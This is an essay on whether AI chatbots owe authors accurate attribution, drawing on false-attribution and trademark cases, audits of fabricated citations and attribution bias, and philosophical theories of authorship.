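The best-known case is *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998). Alan Clark was a Conservative politician who had published successful diaries. The London *Evening Standard* ran a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with his photograph at the top. Under the heading, the newspaper explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw had imagined the entries. Clark won because the heading presented him as the author and the explanation wasn't prominent enough to correct that impression. The newspaper could still parody him if it made clear who was writing.

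Chatbots usually carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. After *Clark*, such a notice probably wouldn't protect a company whose chatbot produced a page of text headed "by Mara Lind", because the notice is less prominent than the name and doesn't mention authorship.

People often ask chatbots to write in somebody's voice, and an older case involved something similar. The *News of the World* interviewed the singer Dorothy Squires, then published a first-person article under her name in words she said were not hers. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), she kept an award of £100 for false attribution under an earlier version of the rule, though the jury had given her far more for libel.

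Section 84 applies only to works, and "Dams kill trout" is almost certainly too short to be one, although an invented abstract would be long enough. It also covers only false claims about who wrote a text, so it doesn't apply when a chatbot reports in its own words that Lind proved something she didn't. And a company that communicates a text to the public is liable only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the attribution is false. It could plausibly deny knowing this about one answer among millions, at least until Lind complains.

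### American law after *Dastar*

American authors once had a similar protection in federal trademark law, which forbids a false "designation of origin". Stephen King used it in 1992 against a film advertised as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man". King had sold the film rights to his story, so he had no copyright claim, but he had taken no part in the film. As Geddes recounts, King testified that his name and reputation were his main assets. The court stopped the film-makers from using his name in the title but let them keep the words "based upon".

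*Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* narrowed this protection in 2003. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means the company that produces the physical objects, in that case videotapes, not the person whose ideas or words they contain. Geddes reads this to mean that creators of intangible works can no longer sue over false designations of origin. She thinks somebody could now sell the imitation drawings as undiscovered works by Kim, leaving him and his estate with no legal claim, and she wants Congress to overturn the decision.

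She may be too pessimistic about misattribution. The Court in Dastar was dealing with a complaint about missing credit, because Dastar had left Fox's name off the tapes. Its reasoning clearly defeats a claim by an American author who wants a name added, but applies less obviously when a company puts a real person's name on something they never made. Since late 2025, judges in New York have allowed several claims of that kind to go ahead.

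### Invented articles under real mastheads

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Guardian*, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in New York. They allege that when a user asks Cohere's Command models for a particular article with search turned off, the models often make up the whole text, and that Cohere uses the publishers' registered trademarks with the invented text. In November 2025, Judge McMahon refused to dismiss these claims (*Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*). The law firm Thompson Coburn considers the trademark part of the ruling the most novel (*Cited and Indicted*, 2025).

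A month later, another New York judge, Sidney Stein, let a related claim proceed against OpenAI. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, explains that the claim concerned trademark dilution, the weakening of a famous mark through somebody else's use of it. The plaintiff complained that its marks appeared in the model's output beside text that contained none of its content. Stein had already allowed dilution claims in the *New York Times* litigation, where OpenAI argued that the marks weren't famous enough. *Journalistic Implications of AI* explains that the law treats a mark as famous only if the general public recognizes it.

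Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary company Merriam-Webster went further when they sued OpenAI in March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*, they object to both invented text and undisclosed omissions in answers that carry their names. If a court accepted the claim about omissions, trademark law would cover some of the bad summaries that the right of integrity misses. OpenAI disputes the allegations. In the reply quoted by The Washington Times (2026), it defends its use of public data for training and doesn't mention false attribution. The two publishers' earlier suit against the search company Perplexity was also still pending that month.

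In these American rulings, the judges had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, and they decided only that the cases could continue, not that any company had broken trademark law. A British court has gone a little further in a case about pictures. Sookman (2025) reports in *Trademark infringement and AI* that the court found Stability AI could be liable because its image model reproduced the photo agency Getty's watermark.

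Trademark law also helps publishers more than the people who write for them. If a chatbot invents a *Guardian* article and puts a real reporter's name on it, the *Guardian* can sue over its mark, but most reporters have no trademark in their names, and neither does Lind. Two voice actors sued the software company Lovo over AI copies of their voices. The court dismissed their federal trademark claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), but allowed claims for breach of contract and under the right of publicity, which protects a person's name, voice and likeness against commercial use without consent.

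### Grammarly's unwitting experts

The right of publicity is also the basis of a lawsuit against the writing program Grammarly. In August 2025 Grammarly added a tool called Expert Review for customers who pay $12 a month. It displayed writing advice next to the names of well-known people without their consent. They included Stephen King and the journalist Kara Swisher, whom Rosenbaum's book also misquoted.

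The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another reporter's article that she was one of the tool's experts. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the tool told users that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and placed comments such as "Sharpen the opening" beside their text, with her name. Users who clicked a comment got a longer suggestion, which the tool described as "inspired" by her. Angwin objects that she never gave the advice and might disagree with it, and that a student who follows it and gets a bad grade may blame her.

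She sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, on behalf of everyone whose name the tool had used. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the company withdrew the tool almost at once, and The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* quotes its admission that it "fell short". Withdrawing the tool doesn't settle whether the company owes the experts money for the months in which it sold subscriptions using their names.

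The word "inspired" resembles the small print under Clark's photograph, since users saw the name first and the qualification only after a click. But Angwin's claim doesn't depend on anyone being deceived, and she could win even if every comment was exactly what she would have advised. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that the right of publicity concerns whether a company used someone's identity for commercial gain, while copyright law concerns whether it copied their work.

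This makes the right of publicity a poor model for a duty to report authors accurately. American courts broadly allow reports on matters of public interest to use people's names, so a chatbot that names Lind when answering a question about trout is unlikely to infringe her right of publicity, whether or not it reports her correctly. If companies needed consent for every name in a paid product, they would have to stop crediting authors.

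### Four questions about a citation

A citation credits an author and tells readers where to check a claim. It can fail to do either, and there are four separate questions to ask about it.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | The model cites "Trout Recovery in Warm Rivers" by Mara Lind, who never wrote it |
| Are its details right? | The model gives the title of Lind's real paper but invents two co-authors |
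| Does it support the claim? | The model cites Lind's real paper for the claim that trout return even in warm water |
| Did the model rely on it? | The model wrote about trout from memory and added a link to Lind's paper afterwards |

A program can check whether a reference exists and whether its details are right by looking it up in library databases. Checking whether the paper supports the claim is harder, because a person or another model has to read it. The hardest thing to check is whether the model relied on the paper, because nobody can tell that from the answer alone.

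### References to papers nobody wrote

The largest comparison of models is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models from eight developers to supply it. They asked for the title, authors, journal and year, plus a PubMed number or a DOI, which are codes that lead to a paper's record online. None of the models could search the web.

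The researchers looked up every title in four databases and sorted 24,518 responses into four groups. A reference was verifiable if the paper existed and the code led to it. It was a partial match if the paper existed but the code led nowhere or to another paper. For example, one model gave the title of an immunotherapy study with the code for an economics paper. The other two groups were fabricated references and refusals to answer.

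Overall, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches and 1.7% were refusals. The overall fabrication rate doesn't describe any particular model very well, because the set included small and old models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references, while Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%. Across the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

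Claude Opus 4.8 achieved its low fabrication rate partly by declining 52.1% of the requests, with the explanation that it couldn't supply reliable details. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time (10.2 ÷ 47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and it fabricated in only 13.0% of all responses. A reader who needs a reference might prefer Sonnet, while an author who would hate to see her name on a nonexistent paper might prefer a model that often declines.

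Topaz and colleagues chose 50 of the 69 passages because the published version already contained a fabricated reference. For some of these, there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence, in which case refusing was probably the best response. The models almost never repeated the published fabrication and usually made up a new one.

Naser's March 2026 audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, covers more subjects. He asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share he classified as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini's rate was far below GPT-4o-mini's 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8%.

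Naser also found that models fabricated more references when he asked for recent work than when he asked for classic work, which makes sense because the training text mentions older papers more often. His figures, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to accept because his own table implies an overall rate of 41.7%, and two groups can't both be above the average of the whole. The direction of the difference is more believable, since he found it in every model.

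His most practical finding is that when at least three models gave the same reference, it existed 95.6% of the time. But checking for agreement works best for famous papers. The real papers that the models cited were mostly well known, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model. If only one model correctly cited Lind's obscure paper, a filter based on agreement would reject it.

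These rates are for models that answer from memory. A chatbot that searches can copy a reference from the page it has found, so it should invent far fewer. But people don't always check what a model gives them, and invented references get published. In a separate audit of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. In one paper about surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

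### The right paper with the wrong authors

Topaz and colleagues found that when a reference could be verified as a real paper, the model gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right list of authors only 51.7%. Usually it named the correct first author and made up the others.

| Model | Verifiable references, as a share of all responses | Correct author list, as a share of verifiable references |
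|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The top two models found real papers about equally often, but one named their authors correctly far more often. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

The scoring was strict. One invented co-author made the whole list wrong, even if the first author was correct. Still, a real co-author loses credit when a name is invented, and if the invented name belongs to a real person, that person gets credit for work they didn't do. Crediting Lind's finding to another scientist is the same double error. It is easy to prevent, because a model that knows only the first author can safely give that name and write "et al."

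An audit can miss these errors. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted it as real if it reached 80. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80, so it passes. That is reasonable for checking whether a paper exists, but a test of whether models credit authors correctly would have to score the names separately.

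### Whose names models leave out

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured both complaints by giving eleven models thousands of quotations without the authors' names. In one version, the researchers asked directly who the author was. In another, they asked for a one-sentence account of the context in which the quotation was written, so the model could choose whether to name anyone.

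Models name famous authors correctly more often than lesser-known ones, so the researchers matched authors by fame before comparing groups. They estimated fame from the number of Google results for each name. One set of 7,964 quotations had equal numbers from white men, white women, Black men and Black women.

Even the best models identified few authors. GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time when asked directly and 13.0% of the time when asked about the context. At least some of that difference comes from the model omitting authors it could have named, so even when a model answers from memory, a missing attribution doesn't always reflect a lack of knowledge. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly identified Alice Walker when asked for the author of a quotation, but left her out when asked about its context.

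Berman and colleagues call this suppression. If M is the set of authors that an answer names, the omission rate is the probability that M is empty when the question doesn't ask for an author:

omission rate = P(M = ∅ | indirect question)

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
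| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |

A single sentence about context may have no room for a name, so leaving one out isn't necessarily a mistake, and Berman and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But brevity can't explain why all eleven models left out white men's names least often.

The cause is less clear. The number of Google results for a name doesn't show how often a particular quotation appears next to that name in the training text. If websites credit white men's quotations more consistently than other people's, the models may have learned the gap from those websites.

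Giving the model the author's name helps a great deal. When the researchers supplied the quotation together with its author and asked about the context again, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right person in only 3.6% to 4.6% of cases, with little difference between the four groups. Weaker models still showed a gap, with Llama 4 Maverick failing for 15.1% of the white men's quotations and 25.6% of the Black women's. A developer could therefore improve attribution, probably with little effort, by including the author's name in the search results given to the model.

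### Whether the source supports the claim

A chatbot that searches will usually cite pages that exist, so the more important question is whether they support what it writes. Researchers measure this in two ways:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences that need support

An answer with one good citation and nine unsupported sentences has a citation precision of 100% and a citation recall of 10%. A reader who clicks on the one link would think the answer is much better supported than it is.

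In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four search chatbots, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision), and that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall). In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested answers to medical questions and found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. The two studies measured different things, so the figures don't show a trend, and current systems very likely do better than the chatbots tested in either study.

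Scholars, like language models, sometimes cite papers for things the papers don't say. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, summarize two reviews. In one, Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 citations from 89 articles in eight leading psychology journals and classified only 81.2% as accurate. In the other, Smith and colleagues checked 250 citations in prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science* and found errors in 25%. The second review had a category for partly supported claims, so some of its errors may be small.

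By this measure, scholars misuse between a fifth and a quarter of their citations, close to the quarter that failed among those given by search chatbots in 2023. The comparison is rough because psychologists usually cite papers for subtler claims than a chatbot makes about the news. Even so, a developer can't defend a model by pointing out that it errs about as often as people do, unless the human error rate is acceptable. Scholars also very rarely cited nonexistent papers before they began using chatbots.

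Models also repeat human errors. Suppose another ecologist wrongly cites Lind as showing that trout return in warm water. A chatbot that finds his paper but not hers can repeat the claim and cite Lind for it, as many scholars do when they copy a reference without reading the source. The model could avoid the error by opening Lind's paper. If it can't, it should write that the other ecologist attributes this finding to her, and cite him.

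### Whether the model used the source

A citation can be correct in every other way and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Some of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed add links only after the model has written the answer. A link added this way may be good evidence for the claim, but it can't be the source of the sentence.

Systems that search before answering can also cite documents they didn't use. Wallat and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can write from what it learned in training and then cite whichever retrieved document seems to fit. In their experiments with one model, up to 57% of the citations appeared not to reflect the documents the model had used.

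A developer can investigate this by removing a cited page from the context and generating the answer again. If the sentence about trout changes or disappears without Lind's paper, the model was probably relying on it. If nothing changes, the model may have been drawing on its training data, or another page may have contained the same finding. To tell these apart, the developer would have to remove every page that mentions the finding. Outsiders can't do this with most chatbots, although some systems show part of the record. McMahon describes a Cohere feature that lists the documents behind an answer and lets users open them.

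Whether a model used the source it cites usually matters less to a reader than whether that source supports the claim. A town council can check a claim against Lind's paper even if the model never used it. Lind has the most reason to care which source the model used when it cites somebody else. If a model takes her finding from her paper but links to a newspaper article that repeats it without her name, the council can still confirm that the trout came back, but it won't learn that Lind discovered this.

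## Is the author wronged, or only the reader misled?

Most of the errors described so far harm the reader and the author together, so they can't show whether Lind has a claim of her own. The case for the author-integrity norm has to show that she does. It has four premises:

1. Readers take a statement attributed to an author as evidence of what the author said.
2. Authors have an interest in not having to answer for words or views that aren't theirs.
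3. A misreport can harm that interest even if the reader learns nothing false about the world, or if the false words flatter the author.
4. A model repeats its misreports to many readers, and the author rarely learns of them.

Therefore the model, or its developer, owes the author a duty not to misreport her.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because people have many interests that nobody has a duty to protect. A baker has an interest in keeping his customers, but a rival may still open a shop next door. The argument also needs the premise that the author's interest is serious enough to justify the burden that respecting it would place on a developer. That burden looks light for quotations, which a simple program can check, and heavier for summaries. How serious the interest is depends on what it means to answer for words that somebody else chose.

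### How much a distrustful reader believes

Chatbots are well known to make mistakes, so premise 1 may be out of date. Readers may come to treat a chatbot's attributions like the dialogue in a historical novel, but they don't seem to yet. In the survey Simon describes, most people who used AI for news trusted the answers.

Distrust would also protect Lind less than one might expect. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that she believes removing dams always brings trout back. He expects a chatbot to attribute this belief to her 90% of the time if she holds it, and 20% of the time if she doesn't. When the chatbot does attribute it to her, he should raise his estimate to 33%:

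P(belief | report) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

He still thinks the report is probably wrong, but he now thinks it more than three times as likely that Lind is careless. The report would leave his opinion of Lind unchanged only if he thought the chatbot was equally likely to make it whether or not it was true, and then he would have no reason to ask the chatbot.

The premise fails when readers can see that the words are imaginary, as in an obvious parody, so a norm based on it doesn't cover those cases.

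### Speaking in an author's name

According to Authors Alliance (2017), an American authors' organization, many authors experience the mutilation of their work as "significantly injurious to their well-being". But distress alone is a weak basis for a duty, so premise 2 needs further support. Hansmann and Santilli point out in *Authors' and Artists' Moral Rights* (1997) that other craftsmen presumably also suffer when somebody spoils their work, and that the law doesn't usually let them prevent it.

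In his 1785 essay *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, Immanuel Kant asked why someone who buys a book may burn it but may not reprint it. He answered that a book is both an object, which the buyer owns, and a speech by the author to the public. Whoever publishes the book conducts the author's business in the author's name, which binds the author as if he had done it himself. A publisher therefore needs a right to hold the author responsible for the speech. Owning an object never gives anyone such a right over another person, so the publisher can get it only by agreement.

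Kant was mainly defending publishers against pirate editions, and he thought the authorized publisher suffered the loss, not the author. Still, his reasoning gives Lind a strong complaint about a fabricated quotation. Pirate printers at least reproduced what the author had written, but putting "Dams kill trout" in quotation marks presents Lind as saying those words to the public, and people will expect her to defend them.

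The essay helps her much less against a bad summary. Kant allowed anyone to abridge, expand or rework a book and publish the result under their own name, because revisers then speak for themselves. He didn't count an unauthorized translation as a counterfeit either. A chatbot that restates Lind's findings in its own words is closer to Kant's reviser than to his pirate.

In *What's Wrong with Copying?*, the legal scholar Abraham Drassinower (2015) develops Kant's idea into a theory of modern copyright. He treats a work as a communicative act and infringement as appropriating someone else's speech. The abstract of an earlier paper, which appears in York University's *Prof Drassinower On "Copyright Infringement As Compelled Speech"*, calls infringement compelled speech because the copier decides what to do with the author's speech without her consent. On this theory, the author's rights cover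 only uses that communicate with someone, and they must leave other people free to reply, even when a reply requires copying without permission.

Jessica Silbey, who reviewed a later Drassinower essay for Jotwell in November 2025, concludes that the theory would allow a company to copy millions of books to train a model, because the company isn't addressing anyone. Lind could object only once the model used her speech to address somebody. A fabricated quotation looks even more like compelled speech than a pirated copy does, because she didn't choose the words. But the model hasn't copied anything, so a theory of copying would need to be extended to cover fabricated quotations.

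McDonagh (2016), in *Two questions for Professor Drassinower*, objects that the theory suits written text better than theatre or music. If a company wants to stage *Waiting for Godot* with women, against the wishes of Beckett's estate, banning the production silences the performers, but allowing it arguably makes Beckett say something he didn't intend. This is less of a problem for a scientific paper, where Lind addresses her readers directly.

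The philosopher Hannah Carnegy-Arbuthnott notes in *In Defence of Honour?* (2023) that, on a Kantian view, an author's complaint about distortion depends on the use of her name. If somebody distorts Lind's paper and publishes it anonymously, they haven't made her say anything. The view also doesn't prove that authors must get credit. Carnegy-Arbuthnott imagines a society where all work is published anonymously. Ideas could still circulate there, and readers might judge them better without being swayed by famous names.

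The author-integrity norm therefore applies once a model names an author. If a chatbot tells the council that trout came back and doesn't mention Lind, it hasn't misreported her. She may still deserve credit, but for a separate reason, such as fairness or helping readers find the original work.

### One name on many papers

Hansmann and Santilli offer an economic argument instead. The French artist Bernard Buffet painted a refrigerator for a charity auction, and the buyer cut it into six panels to sell separately. Buffet sued and won. In their view, the buyer was trading on the value of Buffet's other work. Each of an artist's works advertises the others, so damage to one can lower the value of them all, including those that museums and collectors own. They compare this to a franchise, in which a branch that lowers its standards saves money while the other branches share the damage to the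 name.

This argument applies as much to reports as to works. If chatbots keep telling ecologists that Lind made a sweeping claim based on two lakes, the ecologists may trust her other papers less, and perhaps those of her co-authors. Their reputations would then suffer because the company saved money by not checking.

| Theory | Rewritten paper published under Lind's name | Fabricated quotation | False summary in the model's own words |
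|---|---|---|---|
| Kant: a publisher makes the author speak | Covered | Covered, because it presents her as speaking | Not covered, because the summarizer speaks for itself |
| Drassinower: copying can be compelled speech | Covered | Covered only if the theory extends to invented words | Not covered |
| Hansmann and Santilli: an author's works share a reputation | Covered if it affects her reputation | Covered if it affects her reputation | Covered if it affects her reputation |

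Kant's principle is too narrow to cover summaries, and Carnegy-Arbuthnott finds a broader one in the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's work on defamation. Ripstein argues that people should have to answer only for what is properly attributable to them, not for what others falsely say they did. This principle applies whether or not anyone copied or published a work, so it covers a false summary that names Lind. It is the best support for premise 2.

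### Who decides what a text means

Some literary critics would reject premise 2 because they think authors have no special authority over their texts. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that critics shouldn't judge a poem by what the poet intended. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows the intention, and if not, the intention never became part of the poem. They concluded that a poem "belongs to the public". In *The Death of the Author*, Roland Barthes went further and described a text as a tissue of quotations from many sources, which come together only in the reader. If Lind has no authority over what her paper means, it is hard to see how a misreading could wrong her.

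But both arguments are about literature. Wimsatt and Beardsley make an exception for "practical messages", which succeed only if readers correctly infer the intention behind them. Barthes is discussing writing no longer meant "to act directly upon reality". Lind reports what happened in two lakes and warns against expecting the same elsewhere, so Lind's sentence is a practical message.

Wimsatt and Beardsley don't accept every reading of a poem either. They discuss four lines in which John Donne mentions the "moving of th'earth" and the harm and fear it brings. Another critic, citing Donne's interest in the new astronomy, had connected this with the earth travelling around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer that the lines describe a frightening event that is already over, so Donne must mean an earthquake. They correct the misreading from the words of the poem, without relying on what Donne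 privately thought.

The norm can use the same standard. What Lind published determines what a model may say she wrote, so she can't reject an accurate report because she now regrets the sentence. For novelists and poets, the norm would protect their words and names but leave interpretation open. A model may interpret a novel in a way the novelist hates, as long as it doesn't claim that the novelist agrees.

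Authors can be held responsible for a text even when they have no authority over what it means. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, compares Wimsatt and Beardsley to the judges of William Prynne, an English lawyer who wrote a book against the theatre. In 1634, the judges decided that the book was an attack on the queen and had Prynne fined, imprisoned and mutilated for it. If authors can't control how people interpret their words, they have all the more reason to want those words reported correctly.

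### When the false words flatter

Someone who accepts premise 2 might still think defamation law is enough. On this view, Lind can sue if a misreport damages her reputation, and otherwise she has nothing to complain about.

Carnegy-Arbuthnott replies that defamation law measures damage by the community's existing norms. Falsely claiming that somebody had leprosy was once defamatory because people thought sin caused the disease. But an author may be trying to change what the community thinks. Suppose most river ecologists want to remove dams quickly, and Lind argues in another paper that towns in warm valleys should wait. If a chatbot presents her as a supporter of quick removal, her colleagues may think better of her. She would have no case in defamation, although the chatbot has replaced her objection with the view she objected to.

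Carnegy-Arbuthnott bases her argument on relational autonomy, the idea that people are independent partly through their relations with others. This includes having a say in the norms by which others judge them, which authors can do by publishing. She doesn't think every society has to protect this ability through moral rights. The reasons for doing so arise where the law already treats works as the expression of identifiable people. Science fits this description well, because scientists argue and compete for jobs under their own names.

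Ripstein is concerned with false accusations, but false praise can also leave Lind with something to answer for. If a chatbot wrongly credits her with predicting that trout would return in warm water, and they don't, people will remember her as the ecologist who got it wrong. Hansmann and Santilli also recognize that an artist may want to be known for a certain kind of work even if another kind would sell better. A careful scientist could refuse a reputation for boldness for the same reason.

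The case is weaker when a model only improves the author's style. If it credits Lind with a more elegant sentence that says exactly what she thinks, the harm is slight. Premise 3 is more convincing for views an author rejects than for words she would gladly have written.

### What honesty to the reader leaves out

A more serious objection to premise 3 is that facts about the world include facts about Lind. A reader who is right about trout can still be misled about what she predicted, so a rule against misleading readers already forbids most flattering misreports.

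Some defences of moral rights also appeal to the public's interest. *The Artist as Brand* (Tang, 2012) argues that the American visual-art statute benefits people who buy and look at art. Kant thought that a publisher who issued a falsified edition after the author's death would have to answer to the public, because his obligation to the author had ended. By that reasoning, misquoting Donne today wrongs only the reader.

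Hansmann and Santilli consider this protection of the public incidental, partly because the right of integrity doesn't help when the artist joins in the deception, as Giorgio de Chirico and Salvador Dalí reportedly did by signing other people's paintings. An author can waive a duty owed to her, but not one owed to her readers. In the first case in the table, Lind does what these painters reportedly did. In the other cases, either only she has a complaint or hers is much stronger than the reader's.

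| Case | Honesty to the reader | Duty to Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Lind lets a company publish an exaggerated account of her paper | Breached | Not breached, because she agreed |
| A user asks for a catchy line that Lind never wrote, and the model supplies one under her name | Not breached, because the user knows it is invented | Breached if the line could pass for hers elsewhere |
| A model writes, "I can't check this, but I think Lind found that dams kill trout" | Not breached if the stated doubt matches how reliable the model is | Breached, because the report is still false |
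| A council with cool lakes gets Lind's finding without her warning about warmer water | Barely breached, because the warning doesn't affect its decision | Breached if the answer makes her claim sound general |
| A research funder's software scores applicants from model-written summaries that nobody reads | Hard to apply, because the summaries have no reader | Breached if a false summary of her work lowers Lind's score |

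A defender of the honesty view can stretch it to cover some of these cases, since the catchy line may mislead people who see it later and the software misleads the funder about the applicants. These are good replies, but they leave out Lind, who has the most to lose in both cases.

The council with cool lakes is a harder case for the honesty view, because omitting a condition the reader doesn't need can be honest and still fail Lind, who would have to defend the broader claim. A model trained only to serve readers might learn to drop every condition that doesn't affect their question. Lind can't demand that every short answer include all her doubts, but the model can avoid attributing to her a broader claim than she made. "In two lakes, Lind found that trout returned" is short enough for the council and represents her finding accurately.

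The duties also differ in who may complain. If a company owes honesty only to its readers, Lind can report an error as any stranger could, but the company owes her no answer. If it owes honesty to her too, she can ask for a correction even when the reader was satisfied. This difference matters even in ordinary cases, where both duties forbid the same sentence.

### Misreports that the author can't answer

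Premise 4 may exaggerate Lind's problem, because few people ask chatbots about an obscure ecologist. If 200 people a year ask about her work and 5% of the answers misreport her, she is misreported ten times a year. A single careless newspaper article would reach far more people. A million authors like her would be misreported ten million times a year. That total may justify regulation, but it doesn't strengthen any one author's claim, since each is still misreported only ten times.

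Ten misreports can still matter if one reaches someone reviewing Lind's grant application. The bigger problem is that she doesn't know about them and so can't respond, because they happen in private conversations. When a reviewer misreads her paper in a journal, she can write a reply. Drassinower, as Silbey quotes him, thinks authorship "contemplates responses", and an author can normally respond in turn.

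A reporter who misquotes Lind even once also wrongs her, so the duty doesn't depend on premise 4. That premise is why companies have to prevent misreports instead of waiting for authors to complain.

### Critics and later creators

Adler (2009) argues in *Against Moral Rights* that the right of integrity endangers the art it is supposed to protect, because modifying or even destroying a work can have artistic importance. She also questions why visual art should be an exception to the normal rules of property and contract, in an excerpt that Tushnet (2009) reproduces in *Amy Adler on moral rights*.

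The norm avoids most of this criticism because it doesn't stop anyone from changing a work. People may parody Lind's paper or cut it up, as long as they don't present the result as what she wrote. In *Creative Destruction*, Smith (2019) proposes a similar limit on the right of integrity itself, using the American doctrine of fair use to allow changes that give a work new meaning.

Criticism is a harder problem. Hansmann and Santilli mention that de Chirico sued the Venice Biennale, complaining that an exhibition of his career included too many of his early paintings and too few of his later ones. He objected to the emphasis, as Lind might object to a summary that begins with her doubt. If artists always won such disputes, the public would see only the careers that artists wanted to show. Authors could likewise press companies to replace a critic's description of their work with the authors'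 own. A company that feared complaints might train its models to repeat abstracts, which would mislead readers whenever an abstract exaggerates.

The norm can limit this danger by requiring authors to show that a report misstates what they said. "Lind's evidence is too thin to guide policy" is a judgment about her paper, and she has to put up with it, but "Lind admits that her evidence is too thin to guide policy" is a false report, because she never admitted that.

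### Breach without intent

To lie, a person has to believe that what they say is false. People disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything, so a rule against lying might never apply to one. The duty to the author doesn't depend on belief or intent. Kant required anyone who acted in another's name against that person's will to hand over the profits and make good the losses, whether or not they meant any harm.

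Laws differ on whether intent matters. In the statutes that Hansmann and Santilli compare, the American right of integrity covers only intentional distortion, while the Italian, German and French provisions don't mention intent. Under American libel law, Masson had to prove that he was misquoted knowingly or recklessly, but a person may still have a complaint about an honest misquotation.

Someone can breach a duty without deserving blame. If a careful driver skids on ice and breaks Lind's fence, he may not deserve blame, but he should still offer to repair it. Similarly, a false report gives Lind a reason to ask for a correction, whatever caused the error. Blame, and perhaps damages, should depend on whether the company was careless, for example by ignoring a fault that authors had already reported.

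A duty to take care beforehand and correct errors afterwards is more reasonable than a duty to report every author perfectly, which no model could meet. Punishing every error would also make it safest for companies never to name authors.

### Who owes the duty

Kant imagined a publisher telling the public that he only passes on the writer's thoughts and answers for nothing himself. A company can't say this about a sentence its own model composed. But the model can't bear the whole duty either, because it has no money to pay damages and often no way to reach the people it misinformed. The rule that a model must not misreport an author describes how the model should behave, and people and companies have the duty to make it behave that way.

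Developers have the most influence, because they decide what training rewards and can test a model before its release. A company that builds a search engine on another developer's model chooses which pages the model receives and whether to check its quotations, so it is responsible for those choices. Users who ask an ordinary question and get a false quotation have done nothing wrong, but they take on a duty of their own when they publish it, as Edwards and Rosenbaum did.

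Users also bear more of the responsibility if they ask for an invented quotation and pass it off as real. The Munich court allowed for this possibility in the *GEMA* case.

Sharing the duty shouldn't allow each party to blame the others. If a developer's model alters Lind's sentence, a search company shows it without checking and a newspaper prints it, she needs all three to act. The newspaper should publish a correction, the search company should stop showing the altered sentence, and the developer should find out why the model changed it.

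## What the rule would say, tested on hard cases

A duty to report authors accurately needs wording that developers can train a model to follow and that authors can cite when they complain. Anthropic publishes a long document on how its models should behave, called a constitution, and OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI already ask for

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, limit their honesty norms to sincere assertions, meaning statements the model puts forward as true. These include "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" but not a line of dialogue in a play. They also count selective emphasis as deception and say that summaries must not deceive. Together, these norms forbid many bad summaries of Lind, including some in which every sentence is true.

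The norms protect whoever might be deceived, usually the reader. The constitution protects Lind less. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions the model should give weight to, from people whose interests the model should give weight to, "such as third parties in the conversation". Lind isn't in the conversation, though "such as" leaves room for her. But a model can weigh her interests and still decide that a user's matter more, so this isn't yet a duty to report her accurately.

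The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires models to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". Respecting Lind's work could well include reporting it accurately, but the rule's only two examples are about copying and access. In one, the model declines to print a song's full lyrics, and in the other it declines to get around a newspaper's paywall.

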